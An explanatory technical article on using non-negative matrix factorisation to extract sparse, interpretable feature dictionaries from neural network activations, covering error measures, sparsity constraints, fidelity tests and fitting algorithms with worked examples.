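# Non-negative matrix factorisation for learning sparse feature dictionaries from neural activations

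## What does it mean to factorise a network's activations into non-negative parts?

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates a table of non-negative numbers by the product of two smaller tables, also non-negative. Researchers have used it to separate sound sources, group documents and recognise faces. In interpretability research, which studies what trained neural networks compute between input and output, the original table holds the network's internal activity. One of the smaller tables then lists patterns that recur in that activity, and the other gives the amount of each pattern in each input. Researchers hope that a person can look at the inputs with the largest amounts of a pattern and recognise what they share, such as a dog's head or a patch of grass.

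### From a layer to a table

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of many small units called neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it, adds a constant, and puts the result through a fixed function. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation for that input. In many image networks the fixed function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

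ReLU(x) = max(x, 0)

A ReLU leaves a weighted sum of 3 unchanged and turns a weighted sum of −3 into 0. Its outputs are never negative, so NMF applies to such a layer without adjustment, as Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018) point out in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*. Layers that also output negative values, which are common in language models, need a relaxed version of the method.

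To build the table, a researcher picks one layer, runs the network on n inputs and records the activations of the layer's d neurons for each input. The result is the activation matrix A, which has a row for each input and a column for each neuron.

A convolutional layer, the standard kind in image networks, outputs an h × w × c block of activations for each image. The block holds c numbers, one per channel, at each position on a coarse h × w grid laid over the image. A channel applies the same weights everywhere on the grid, so it counts as one neuron with many activations per image. Collins and colleagues turn each position of each image into a row of c numbers and stack the rows from all the images into one matrix. For a 14 × 14 grid with 512 channels, 100 images give 19,600 rows and 512 columns.

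The factorisation does not use information about where each row came from. Shuffling the rows of A only shuffles the rows of the result, which is why Collins and colleagues call the matrix a "bag of features". The researcher still knows which position each row belongs to, and can map the amounts of one pattern back onto the grid as a heat map over each image. Researchers can also average over the grid first and keep one row per image. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, contrast two NMF-based methods on this point. ICE factorises the full grid and can locate its patterns, while CRAFT factorises after averaging, so its patterns carry no location.

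### Patterns over neurons instead of single neurons

We can sometimes interpret A one column at a time, by looking at the inputs that activate a neuron most and giving that neuron a name. This fails when a neuron takes part in several unrelated concepts, which researchers call superposition, because a high activation is then ambiguous. It also fails when one concept appears as joint activity in several neurons, since no single column captures it.

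A tiny example makes the ambiguity concrete. Take a layer with three neurons and suppose that its activity consists of two patterns. Pattern d₁ = (1, 1, 0) activates neurons 1 and 2 equally, and pattern d₂ = (0, 1, 1) activates neurons 2 and 3 equally. Three inputs produce these rows:

| Activations (row of A) | Code (row of Z) | How the row comes about |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 0) | (2, 0) | 2·d₁ |
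| (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1) | d₂ |
| (2, 3, 1) | (2, 1) | 2·d₁ + d₂ |

Neuron 2 belongs to both patterns. It is active for all three inputs, most strongly for the last, but you can't tell from its activations alone which pattern produced them. The middle column of the table shows how much each pattern contributes. For the last input, 2 of neuron 2's 3 units come from d₁ and 1 comes from d₂.

Each pattern is a feature, and the features together, written as the rows of a matrix D with k rows and d columns, form the dictionary. (Papers on vision often call a feature a concept, and papers on optimisation call it an atom.) The k numbers that give the amount of each feature in one input are that input's code, and the codes of all inputs form the matrix Z, with n rows and k columns. NMF is the approximation

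A ≈ ZD, with every entry of Z and of D at least zero.

The activations of input i (row i of A) are approximately a weighted sum of features, z_i1·d₁ + z_i2·d₂ + … + z_ik·d_k. In the example, k is 2 and the match is exact. With real activations the match is only approximate, and Z and D are commonly chosen to minimise the sum of squared differences between the entries of A and ZD.

The researcher supplies A and chooses k, and the fitting procedure computes both Z and D. This is nontrivial, at least when k is small, because the two factors have far fewer entries than A. The matrix with 19,600 rows and 512 columns holds about ten million numbers. With k = 20, Z and D together hold about 400,000, or 4% of that. That is too few to store every entry of A separately, so a good fit has to rely on regularities in which neurons are active together.

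### Adding without cancelling

Every term in the weighted sum is zero or positive, so if d₁ contributes 2 units to neuron 1, no other feature can cancel them. A feature with a large coefficient in an input's code therefore adds activity to all of that feature's neurons in the reconstruction, and the reconstruction is wrong wherever the data lacks that activity. This restriction is the main reason NMF's features are readable, because a person can examine one feature without considering whether others subtract part of it.

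Donoho and Stodden, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, put the same restriction in geometric terms. Treat each row of A as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Non-negative rows all lie in one corner of that space, the positive orthant, where no coordinate drops below zero. The points that the features can produce are

{ z₁·d₁ + z₂·d₂ + … + z_k·d_k : every z_j ≥ 0 }

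and they form a cone with its tip at the origin. The features point along its edges, and since they have no negative entries, the whole cone stays inside the orthant. An exact factorisation amounts to a cone with k generating features that contains every data point. In an approximate one, the reconstructions lie in the cone and the data lie somewhere near it. More than one cone can hold the same data, so the dictionary is not automatically unique. The length of a feature carries no information either: doubling d₁ and halving all of its coefficients changes nothing in the product.

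In the three-neuron example, the cone is a flat wedge between the rays through (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). It consists of the non-negative points where neuron 2 equals neuron 1 plus neuron 3. The row (2, 2, 0) lies on one edge, (0, 1, 1) on the other, and (2, 3, 1) between them.

Suppose a new input activates only neuron 1, giving (1, 0, 0), which is outside the wedge. If coefficients could be negative, the best reconstruction would be ⅔d₁ − ⅓d₂ = (⅔, ⅓, −⅓), with a squared error of ⅓. The d₂ term only cancels some of the unwanted activity on neuron 2, and it also gives neuron 3 a negative activation, which a ReLU neuron can never have. With non-negative coefficients, the best reconstruction is ½d₁ = (½, ½, 0), with a squared error of ½. The fit is worse, but the code is easier to interpret because it contains some d₁ and no d₂.

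That zero also shows where NMF's sparsity comes from. In the example, the non-negativity constraint stops a coefficient at zero when it would otherwise have been negative, and the same constraint produces similar zeros in the dictionary. So NMF usually produces sparse codes (few features per input) and often a sparse dictionary (few neurons per feature), although nothing in its objective rewards zeros. Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, calls this sparseness "somewhat of a side-effect rather than a goal" and complains that the user cannot control how much of it there is.

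### Four methods, one approximation problem

NMF is one of several ways to learn a dictionary from the activations in A. In the interpretability literature, four methods minimise the same squared error, ‖A − ZD‖², the sum of squared differences over all entries, as Fel, Boutin and colleagues show. The methods differ in the constraints they place on Z and D.

| Method | Constraint on the codes Z | Constraint on the dictionary D |
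|---|---|---|
| k-means | a single 1 in each row, zeros elsewhere | none |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | none | rows perpendicular to each other, each of length 1 |
| NMF | no negative entries | no negative entries |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | output of an encoder network, at most K non-zero entries per row | none |

**k-means** sorts the inputs into k groups and represents each input by the average of its group. Each reconstruction lies among real activations because it is an average of them. But each input gets exactly one feature, which is a serious limitation for an input such as a photograph containing both a dog and grass. On the example with k = 2, the best k-means can do is to group (2, 2, 0) with (2, 3, 1) and reconstruct both as (2, 2.5, 0.5), which loses the fact that the third input contains both patterns.

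PCA, by contrast, permits any mixture, with any signs, and for a given k no other choice of Z and D gives a lower squared error (the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem). But its features can cancel each other out. The features d₁ and d₂ are not perpendicular, because they share neuron 2, so PCA cannot return both. It could return, up to length, (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 1, 2), which span the same plane and reconstruct all three rows perfectly. The row (0, 1, 1) is then half of one plus half of the other, with the activity on neuron 1 cancelling out. Any two perpendicular directions in that plane include at least one with mixed signs, so choosing a different pair does not avoid the problem. Fel and colleagues also object that PCA can give negative values when reconstructing activations after a ReLU, and that it can miss a concept present in every image, such as the dog's head in a collection of dogs, because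 it looks for directions in which the data vary.

NMF lies between k-means and PCA. An input may contain several features, and features may overlap on the same neurons, but they combine only by addition. When A is non-negative, any k-means solution also satisfies NMF's constraints, since averages of non-negative rows are non-negative. Any NMF solution is a product of two matrices with inner size k, and PCA attains the lowest error of any such product. So for the same A and k, the best possible error is lowest for PCA, then NMF, then k-means, with ties allowed. This takes PCA as the table states it, without first subtracting the mean from the data. A real fitting procedure may not reach the best possible error.

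The other methods fit the entries of Z directly, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes each code from the activations using a small network called an encoder. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) write the standard form as Z = σ(AW + b), where W is a weight matrix, b is a constant, and σ is a simple non-linear function applied to each entry. For the three rows of the example, an encoder that copies neurons 1 and 3 already outputs the right codes. Standard SAE codes are non-negative, as in NMF, but the dictionary may contain negative entries, so one feature can lower a neuron's activation that another has raised. A limit K on the number of active features also makes sparsity an explicit requirement, whereas in NMF it is a by-product.

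In all four methods, a dictionary that reconstructs A well describes what is in the layer, but not which parts the network uses. Fel, Boutin and colleagues give the example of grass in photographs of St Bernards. A grass feature may be needed to reconstruct the activations yet make no difference to whether the network classifies the photograph as a St Bernard. They therefore assess a feature's importance separately, by changing its coefficient and measuring the effect on the output.

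### Parts of faces, and data without parts

Paatero and Tapper (1994), in *Positive matrix factorization*, presented NMF as a new variant of factor analysis, which explains many measured quantities through a few hidden ones. Lee and Seung made it widely known in 1999 by applying it to photographs of faces, with pixels instead of neurons as the columns of A. The learned features resembled mouths, noses and eyes, whereas PCA on the same kind of data gives features that spread over the whole face. The intuition is that a whole is usually built by adding parts, such as a nose to a face, without subtracting anything. Nearly two decades later, Collins and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to apply NMF to the activations of an already trained network.

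Non-negativity does not always produce parts. Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, report that NMF yields no interpretable features on natural image patches (small squares cut from ordinary photographs). The experiment behind this remark is in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (2009), which ran several methods on the same data. On two sets of roughly 2,400 face images each, with k = 49, NMF gave localised features. On 100,000 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, with k = 64, neither NMF nor PCA did. Dictionary learning, which penalises the size of the coefficients and lets both factors take either sign, found localised features on the patches, with about ten active features per patch.

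This comparison does not isolate the effect of the sign constraint, because the patches for dictionary learning were centred by subtracting their mean. NMF cannot work on centred data because centring creates negative numbers. However, PCA was also run on centred data and still failed, so centring alone is not enough.

Hoyer's experiments support the same conclusion. He reproduced the facial parts on the face database that Lee and Seung had used, but NMF returned features that covered the entire face on a second database, where the faces were less carefully aligned. He also applied NMF to natural image patches, which he filtered and split into two non-negative channels, one for positive and one for negative contrast. The features were round blobs rather than the oriented edges that image researchers expect from such data.

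NMF tends to find parts when the data are sums of parts and each part stays on the same columns from row to row. A mouth that moves around the image breaks the second condition because it lands on different pixels each time. A ReLU does not guarantee that a network's activations meet these conditions, so this has to be tested empirically.

Hoyer remedied this by setting the sparseness directly, on a scale from 0 (all entries equal) to 1 (a single non-zero entry). With the sparseness of the codes set to 0.85, NMF learned oriented edges from the natural patches instead of blobs. Recovering facial parts from the badly aligned faces required sparseness in the dictionary instead. On the well-aligned faces, where plain NMF had already learned parts, setting the sparseness of the codes to 0.8 and leaving the dictionary unconstrained produced whole faces.

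## Which reconstruction error should the factorisation minimise?

In a real layer, ZD never matches the activations exactly, so a researcher has to decide which mismatches are worse. The squared error used so far is one way to score them, but two others are common in the wider NMF literature and can lead to different features.

### Three ways to score a mismatch

Here x is one activation and y is its reconstruction, the matching entry of ZD. Each measure defines an error for the pair, and the total error is the sum over all entries of A. Logarithms are natural.

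| Error | Cost of one entry | Implied noise | Cost of 10 as 8 | Cost of 1 as 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared (Frobenius) | (x − y)² | Gaussian, added | 4 | 4 |
| Generalised Kullback–Leibler (KL) | x log(x/y) − x + y | Poisson | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| Itakura–Saito | x/y − log(x/y) − 1 | gamma, multiplied | 0.03 | 0.43 |

The ordinary KL divergence compares two probability distributions. The generalised form has the extra terms −x + y because the entries of an activation matrix don't sum to 1. Without those terms, reconstructing 1 as 3 would give an error of −1.10, so overshooting would lower the total error.

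Both reconstructions in the table are off by 2, so their squared errors are equal, even though 8 is a fairly good approximation of 10 and 3 is a bad approximation of 1. The KL divergence is about four times as large for the second reconstruction as for the first, and the Itakura–Saito divergence is about sixteen times as large.

All three belong to one family, the β-divergences. Févotte and Idier (2010), in *Algorithms for nonnegative matrix factorization with the β-divergence*, define it for β other than 0 and 1 as

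d_β(x, y) = (x^β + (β − 1)·y^β − β·x·y^(β−1)) / (β(β − 1))

Setting β = 2 gives half the squared error. As β approaches 1 the formula approaches KL, and as β approaches 0 it approaches Itakura–Saito. Values in between are also allowed. Multiplying both x and y by c multiplies the error by c^β. Reconstructing 100 as 80 therefore gives 100 times the error of reconstructing 10 as 8 under squared error, 10 times under KL, and the same error under Itakura–Saito.

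The choice of error matters when some neurons have much larger activations than others. Suppose one neuron typically outputs 100 and another typically outputs 1. A 20% error on the first adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error as a 20% error on the second, so a small dictionary will mostly describe the neurons with large activations. Févotte and Idier report a similar effect in a piano recording. Minimising the Itakura–Saito divergence recovered the hammer hits on the strings and the faint residual noise accurately, while minimising squared error or KL divergence missed them or badly degraded them. It's less clear that a network's small activations need to be reconstructed accurately. A small activation may be irrelevant, or it may matter because a later layer multiplies it by a large weight.

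### Noise models and exact zeros

Choosing an error amounts to choosing a noise model. If y is the true signal and x is a noisy recording of it, minimising the error finds the Z and D that make the recorded activations most probable. For Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation s everywhere, the negative log-probability of x is (x − y)²/(2s²) plus a constant, which is squared error up to scale. If x is a Poisson variable with mean y, it is y − x log y plus terms that don't involve y, and KL depends on y in the same way. Itakura–Saito follows similarly if x equals y times a gamma-distributed factor with mean 1. The typical size of the noise is constant in the Gaussian model, proportional to the square root of y in the Poisson model, and proportional to y in the gamma model.

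None of these noise models describes a ReLU layer well. The same image normally produces the same activations every time, so the reconstruction error is whatever the k features leave out, not random noise. Poisson noise would produce only whole numbers, Gaussian noise would produce some negative activations, and gamma noise would never produce a zero. The models are more useful here as a summary of which errors each measure penalises only lightly.

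Zeros are also a practical problem, because the Itakura–Saito loss contains −log x and is therefore infinite at x = 0 for every positive reconstruction. The documentation for scikit-learn's NMF routine, `sklearn.decomposition.non_negative_factorization`, states that the input must contain no zeros for this loss. One can add a small constant to every activation and every reconstruction, but the loss then depends heavily on that constant. With an offset of 0.01, reconstructing 0 as 0.1 gives a loss of 1.49, about 55 times the loss from reconstructing 10 as 8. With an offset of 0.0001, reconstructing 0 as 0.1 gives a loss of 5.91. In a layer with many zeros, the fit would mainly reduce errors on inactive neurons, and the arbitrary choice of offset would determine how strongly it favoured them.

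KL can be used with data that contain zeros, since a zero reconstructed as y adds y to the loss. But the loss is infinite when a positive entry is reconstructed as zero (*Algorithms for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization with the Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, 2020), so every active neuron needs at least one feature that covers it, however weak its activity.

With the three-neuron dictionary from earlier, d₁ = (1, 1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1, 1), the choice of error changes the code for the activations (10, 8, 0.1). Minimising squared error gives the code (9, 0), which leaves out the faint activity on neuron 3. Minimising KL gives roughly (8.96, 0.09), because only d₂ can reconstruct activity on neuron 3. The KL code retains more information but has no zero entry.

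### What activation studies use

Squared error is the usual choice for activations. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) introduced ICE in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. They minimise the norm of A − ZD, which has the same solutions as minimising its square. CRAFT has the same objective in the unified formulation of Fel and colleagues. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) add a term concerning the network's predictions to half the squared error. None of them gives a reason for preferring squared error to KL when setting out the objective.

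Convenience probably explains some of the use of squared error. Zhang and colleagues built their implementation partly on scikit-learn, where it is the default. Better reasons are that squared error is finite whatever the pattern of zeros, and that it lets NMF be compared directly with PCA, k-means and sparse autoencoders. It also remains defined when activations are negative, as in the language-model layers that *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) factorises with semi-NMF. But KL would also work on a ReLU layer, and comparing the two on the same activations would show whether neurons with low activations carry features that squared error misses.

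### Preprocessing changes the error

NMF cannot use centred data, because centring creates negative entries. PCA uses the mean as a baseline, so its features only have to describe departures from the average. Zhang and colleagues list the lack of such a bias term among NMF's limitations relative to PCA.

Without a baseline term, NMF has to use features to represent activity that every input shares. If we add 1 to every activation in the earlier three-input example, the rows become (3, 3, 1), (1, 2, 2) and (3, 4, 2). Two features can no longer reproduce these rows exactly, but three can if the third is the constant pattern (1, 1, 1). This isn't always bad for interpretation, because the shared pattern may be of interest, like the dog's head that PCA can miss. Shifting a layer with negative values upwards until every value is positive adds the same kind of shared activity, and *Understanding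 AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that preprocessing negative activations may distort the structure of the activation space.

Multiplying a neuron's activations by a positive number preserves their signs and leaves zeros at zero, but it can change how much that neuron's errors count in the fit. Multiplying all activations of neuron j by s, fitting the factorisation, and then dividing column j of the dictionary by s gives the same result as fitting the original data with neuron j's squared errors weighted by s². Under KL the weight is s, and under Itakura–Saito the scaling has no effect.

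Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation gives more weight to neurons whose activations vary little, while still minimising squared error. However, a neuron that is almost always near zero can get a huge weight, so that the dictionary describes its rare activations. Rescaling is sensible when a neuron's scale is no reason to weight it more heavily, but it discards useful information when scale reflects the neuron's importance to later layers.

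Inputs can be rescaled in the same way, by dividing each row of A by its length. A weakly activated image then counts as much as a strongly activated one with the same relative error. Multiplying the codes by the original lengths afterwards restores their scale, but the dictionary will generally differ from the one fitted to unscaled rows.

### Setting the level of sparsity

The zeros in NMF's codes are a by-product, so their number varies widely with the data and k. Fel and colleagues factorised the penultimate-layer activations of three image networks, using 16,000 images for each of ten classes. The share of zeros in the NMF codes was 68% for EfficientNetV2, 64% for MobileNetV2 and 44% for ResNet50, which means that a ResNet50 image used more than half of the features on average.

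More features don't necessarily help either. Hoyer showed this in *Non-negative sparse coding* with 3 × 3 images built from ten known features: six single horizontal and vertical bars, and four double bars. NMF found the single bars with k = 6, but with k = 10 it missed the double bars and got some of the single ones wrong. Any double bar is the sum of two single ones, so six features already reconstruct the data perfectly and learning the other four can't reduce the squared error. The problem is extreme in an overcomplete dictionary, which has more features than the layer has neurons, because one feature per neuron already reconstructs the activations perfectly and a more informative dictionary can't lower the error.

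Hoyer's remedy was an L1 penalty, which charges for the sum of the coefficients:

minimise ½‖A − ZD‖² + λ · (sum of all entries of Z), with Z and D non-negative and every feature of length 1

A larger λ gives sparser codes. Suppose there is a single feature of length 1, proportional to (1, 1, 0). For the input (2, 2, 0), the best coefficient is 2.83 without a penalty and 2.33 with λ = 0.5, because the penalty subtracts λ from it. For the input (0.5, 0, 0), the best coefficient is 0.35 without a penalty. Subtracting 0.5 would make it negative, so it becomes zero instead. The penalty therefore removes weak uses of the feature, but it also shrinks strong ones, and the reconstruction of (2, 2, 0) falls to about (1.65, 1.65, 0).

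With this penalty and ten features, Hoyer recovered all ten bars. The test is tiny and artificial, but it isolates why sparsity can matter, because a dedicated double-bar feature lowers the penalty without lowering the reconstruction error.

The condition on feature length is essential because rescaling could otherwise shrink the penalty towards zero without making Z any sparser. Doubling a feature and halving its coefficients leaves ZD and the reconstruction error unchanged, but doing this for every feature halves the penalty. In the three-input example, the coefficients sum to 6. If every feature is made 1,000 times as long, they sum to 0.006, with the same reconstruction and the same zeros. Marmin, Goulart and Févotte (2022) show in *Majorization-minimization for Sparse Nonnegative Matrix Factorization with the β-divergence* that the problem without this condition has no minimum, because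 moving more scale from Z to D always improves a solution.

Fixing the length of every feature closes this loophole, but the penalty then depends on how length is defined. Hoyer fixes the square root of the sum of squares. A single bar has three pixels and a double bar has six, so drawing a double bar at brightness 1 takes a coefficient of √6 ≈ 2.45 with the dedicated feature, compared with a total of 2√3 ≈ 3.46 with two single bars. Marmin and colleagues instead make the entries of each feature sum to 1, for practical convenience. The dedicated feature then needs a coefficient of 6, and the two single bars need 3 each, which gives the same total.

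The tie occurs because, when each feature's entries sum to 1, an input's coefficients always add up to the total activity in its reconstruction. An L1 penalty then lowers that total and can still produce zeros, but it doesn't favour the sparser of two codes that give the same reconstruction. Marmin and colleagues also treat a penalty on the logarithms of the coefficients, which promotes sparsity more aggressively and doesn't have this limitation. Because the effect of an L1 penalty depends on normalisation, researchers who report one should say how they normalised the features.

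Choosing λ still takes trial and error, since it doesn't correspond to any particular number of zeros. Hoyer's later method, whose results on faces and image patches appeared above, fixes the sparseness directly. For a vector x of n numbers, it is

sparseness(x) = (√n − (sum of |x_i|) / √(sum of x_i²)) / (√n − 1)

Multiplying x by a constant doesn't change the value, so the constraint can't be met just by moving scale between Z and D. The value is 0.59 for (1, 1, 0, 0) but 0.72 for (10, 1, 1, 1), which has no zeros. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) remarks that the formula arguably measures skewness instead of sparsity.

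Hoyer constrains the coefficients of one feature across all inputs, a column of Z. Each feature then concentrates on a limited set of inputs, but an individual input can still use many features, which is a problem if the goal is a few features per input. The constraint also requires every feature to be equally sparse, which seems wrong for activations where some patterns are common and others rare.

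A hard limit constrains each input's code directly by allowing at most K non-zero coefficients per row of Z. It doesn't shrink the remaining coefficients or depend on the lengths of the features. However, it makes the search harder. With 100 features and K = 5, there are about 75 million possible sets of five, so practical algorithms rely on shortcuts. A fixed K also allows a plain photograph as many features as a crowded one. I expect this to matter more for a dictionary covering many kinds of image than for one fitted to a single class.

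### Does the network behave the same way?

All of the errors above compare the original activations with their reconstruction. Interpretability researchers usually also want the factorisation to preserve what the network does with the activations, which is called behavioural fidelity. They can test this by running h, the part of the network after the chosen layer, on both the original activations A and the reconstruction ZD, then comparing the outputs.

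For classification, Zhang and colleagues measure the share of inputs that keep the same predicted label. For numerical outputs, they add up the absolute changes and divide by the total size of the original outputs. Only the second measure reflects changes in a score that leave the predicted label the same.

A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a good result on either. Bhusal and colleagues explain why with a first-order approximation: the change in output is roughly the reconstruction error multiplied by the slope of h, so an error in a steep direction has a large effect. The activations (10, 8, 0.1) make this concrete. Their squared-error code was (9, 0), which reconstructs them as (9, 9, 0). Suppose the network chooses class B over class A whenever

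20·(neuron 3) − 0.1·(neuron 1)

is positive. The original activations give 2 − 1 = 1, so the answer is B. The reconstruction gives 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, and the answer changes to A. Almost all of the squared error, 2 out of 2.01, came from neurons 1 and 2, where it hardly mattered. The fatal part was the missing 0.1 on neuron 3. The KL code would have kept the right class here, but only by luck, since KL doesn't take the weights of later layers into account either.

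This happens in trained networks too. Bhusal and colleagues took images that ResNet-34 classified correctly and replaced their activations with reconstructions. With CRAFT, accuracy on the "train" class fell from 100% to 40%. They chose to highlight this example, so it shouldn't be taken as CRAFT's average performance. The drop is still surprising because CRAFT usually fits each dictionary to images of a single class. Label agreement within one class is a lenient test, since even replacing every train image's activations with the class average would often preserve the label.

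FACE adds the outputs to the objective:

minimise ½‖A − ZD‖² + μ · KL(class probabilities from A, class probabilities from ZD)

This KL term compares the network's predictions, whereas the KL error discussed earlier compares activations. A larger μ puts more weight on preserving the predictions. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities add up to at most √(2·KL), so a KL of 0.02 limits their sum to 0.2. The bound uses the KL measured after fitting, so it doesn't predict how small the KL will be, and it covers only the inputs on which the KL was measured.

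FACE kept accuracy at 100% for every class in the same test, though this is less impressive because its extra term rewards agreement with the original predictions. The change of objective also changed the explanation. On photographs of rabbits, CRAFT's most important feature was the head, while FACE's was the fur on the body.

Fidelity also has a trivial solution. A dictionary with one feature per neuron reproduces A exactly and preserves every output, but it explains no more than the individual neurons do. A fidelity score should therefore be reported with the number of features and the sparsity of the codes.

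## How are the dictionary and the codes fitted together?

Almost all NMF algorithms start with a guess for both the dictionary D and the codes Z. They adjust Z while holding D fixed, then adjust D while holding Z fixed, and repeat until the error stops falling.

### Why the updates alternate

Fitting the dictionary and the codes jointly is not a convex problem, even with one input, one neuron and one feature. If the activation is 1, the squared error is (1 − zd)². Both z = 2, d = 0.5 and z = 0.5, d = 2 give an error of zero. Halfway between them, z and d are both 1.25, their product is 1.56, and the error is 0.32. A convex (bowl-shaped) function can't rise like this between two of its lowest points. An algorithm that only takes steps that reduce the error may therefore stop before it reaches the best solution.

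With d fixed at 2, however, the error is (1 − 2z)², a parabola with a single lowest point. For full matrices, the error is likewise a convex function of Z when D is fixed. Each input's code affects only that input's reconstruction, so the problem splits into n separate non-negative least squares (NNLS) problems with k unknowns each. When Z is fixed instead, it splits into one NNLS problem per neuron.

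Gillis (2014) notes in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that the full problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. One exact method takes on the order of (nd)^(k²) operations, where k is the number of features, so with 20 features the exponent is 400.

Practical algorithms instead search for a stationary point, where no small change to a single entry gives a first-order improvement. At such a point, the slope of the loss is zero for every positive entry of Z and D, and zero or positive for every entry at zero, so raising that entry wouldn't help.

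### Multiplicative updates

The best-known algorithm comes from Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*. It is ordinary gradient descent with an unusual step size. For half the squared error, the slope with respect to the codes is

ZDDᵀ − ADᵀ

where ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a matrix. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple η of the slope from each entry:

z_ij ← z_ij − η_ij · (ZDDᵀ)_ij + η_ij · (ADᵀ)_ij

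Only the middle term can make the result negative. Lee and Seung choose a separate step size for every entry,

η_ij = z_ij / (ZDDᵀ)_ij

With this choice the middle term equals −z_ij and cancels the first term exactly, as Cho (2025), in *Lee and Seung (2000)'s Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, works through line by line. What remains is a multiplication:

z_ij ← z_ij · (ADᵀ)_ij / (ZDDᵀ)_ij

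The same argument for the dictionary gives

d_jl ← d_jl · (ZᵀA)_jl / (ZᵀZD)_jl

Everything on the right-hand side is non-negative, so Z and D stay non-negative without clipping. The numerator measures how well a feature matches the actual activations, and the denominator measures how well it matches the current reconstruction. A coefficient grows if the reconstruction contains too little of the feature and shrinks if it contains too much.

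The three rows from the earlier example are (2, 2, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (2, 3, 1). If all codes start at 1 and the features start at (1, 1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1, 1), every row has the same reconstruction, (1.5, 2, 1.5), and the total squared error is 7.5.

| Activations | Match with data (row of ADᵀ) | Match with reconstruction (row of ZDDᵀ) | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 0) | (4, 3) | (4.25, 4.25) | (0.94, 0.71) |
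| (0, 1, 1) | (1.5, 2) | (4.25, 4.25) | (0.35, 0.47) |
| (2, 3, 1) | (5.5, 5) | (4.25, 4.25) | (1.29, 1.18) |

This update of the codes lowers the total error to about 3.48. The dictionary update that follows changes the features to about (1.16, 1.21, 0.22) and (0.55, 1.21, 0.50) and lowers the error to 1.54. The true features are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), so the two entries that should be zero are still about 0.22 and 0.55. A positive entry multiplied by a positive factor never becomes exactly zero, except through rounding.

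The step sizes aren't small, so it isn't obvious that the error can't go up. Lee and Seung prove that it can't by replacing the error with a simpler function that lies above it. Consider one input with activations a and current code c, and write F(z) = ½‖a − zD‖² for its error with code z. Define

G(z) = F(c) + (slope of F at c) · (z − c) + ½ · Σ_j (cDDᵀ)_j / c_j · (z_j − c_j)²

G equals F at the current code. Everywhere else G is at least as large, because the difference works out to

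G(z) − F(z) = ¼ · Σ_i Σ_j (DDᵀ)_ij · c_i · c_j · (u_i − u_j)², where u_j = (z_j − c_j) / c_j

and every factor in that sum is non-negative. The step relies on non-negative features, since with mixed signs some entries of DDᵀ could be negative. G has no terms that combine two different coefficients, so its minimum is easy to find, and it is exactly the multiplicative update. Moving from c to this minimum cannot raise G, and F is never above G, so the error can't rise either. The argument for the dictionary is the same with the roles swapped.

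### Two ways to get stuck

The updates can lower the error and still end at a poor solution. If both features start as (1, 1, 1) and all codes start at 1, the two features have the same numerators and denominators at every update, so they stay identical and are equivalent to one feature. On the three example rows, a single feature can't bring the squared error below 1.61, while two different features can bring it to zero. Starting from random numbers avoids this problem.

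Zeros are a more persistent problem. Suppose the algorithm has the correct dictionary, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and the code for (2, 2, 0) starts at (0, 1). The first coefficient is zero, so multiplication can't change it. The second is multiplied by 2/2 = 1, so it doesn't change either. The code stays at (0, 1) with a squared error of 6, although (2, 0) would give an error of zero. Raising the first coefficient even slightly would reduce the error, so (0, 1) isn't a stationary point.

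Lee and Seung wrote that repeated updates are guaranteed to converge to a locally optimal factorisation. They proved only that the error never rises, and the example shows that convergence to a local optimum can fail once a zero appears. Cho recommends starting with positive entries for this reason, but rounding can still turn a very small entry into an exact zero.

In *Accelerated Multiplicative Updates and Hierarchical ALS Algorithms for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Gillis and Glineur (2011) use a simple fix, raising every entry below 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹⁶ after each update. Any limit of the modified algorithm is a stationary point of the problem in which every entry must be at least 10⁻¹⁶. In their tests on face images and text, the original version got stuck while the modified one kept improving slightly. They consider the fix especially important for data with many zeros, which many ReLU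 layers produce.

Recovery can be slow, though. In the stuck example, each update would multiply the first coefficient by about 4, so the coefficient would take around 27 updates to grow from 10⁻¹⁶ to an ordinary size.

### Other ways to take each half-step

**Coordinate descent**, which the NMF literature calls hierarchical alternating least squares (HALS), updates one feature at a time and solves for its coefficients exactly:

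z_ij ← max(0, ((ADᵀ)_ij − Σ_{l≠j} z_il · (DDᵀ)_lj) / (DDᵀ)_jj)

The sum removes what the other features already explain. The division finds the best coefficient for what is left, and the maximum replaces a negative result with zero. HALS can set a coefficient to exactly zero and later make it positive again. In the stuck example above, one pass takes the code from (0, 1) to (1.5, 0.25) and the squared error from 6 to 0.375. The dictionary update has the same form, with ZᵀA and ZᵀZ in place of ADᵀ and DDᵀ.

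**Projected gradient descent** subtracts a multiple of the error's slope and replaces any negative results with zero. The step size is hard to choose because small steps are slow and large ones can raise the error. A step of 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of DDᵀ never raises the error. In the three-row example that step is 1/4.25, and since every code starts at 1, the first update happens to match the multiplicative update.

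**Alternating NNLS** holds the dictionary fixed while it solves for the best codes, then holds those codes fixed while it solves for the best dictionary. A common way to solve each step is an active-set method, which starts with a guess about which coefficients are zero, solves for the rest and corrects the guess.

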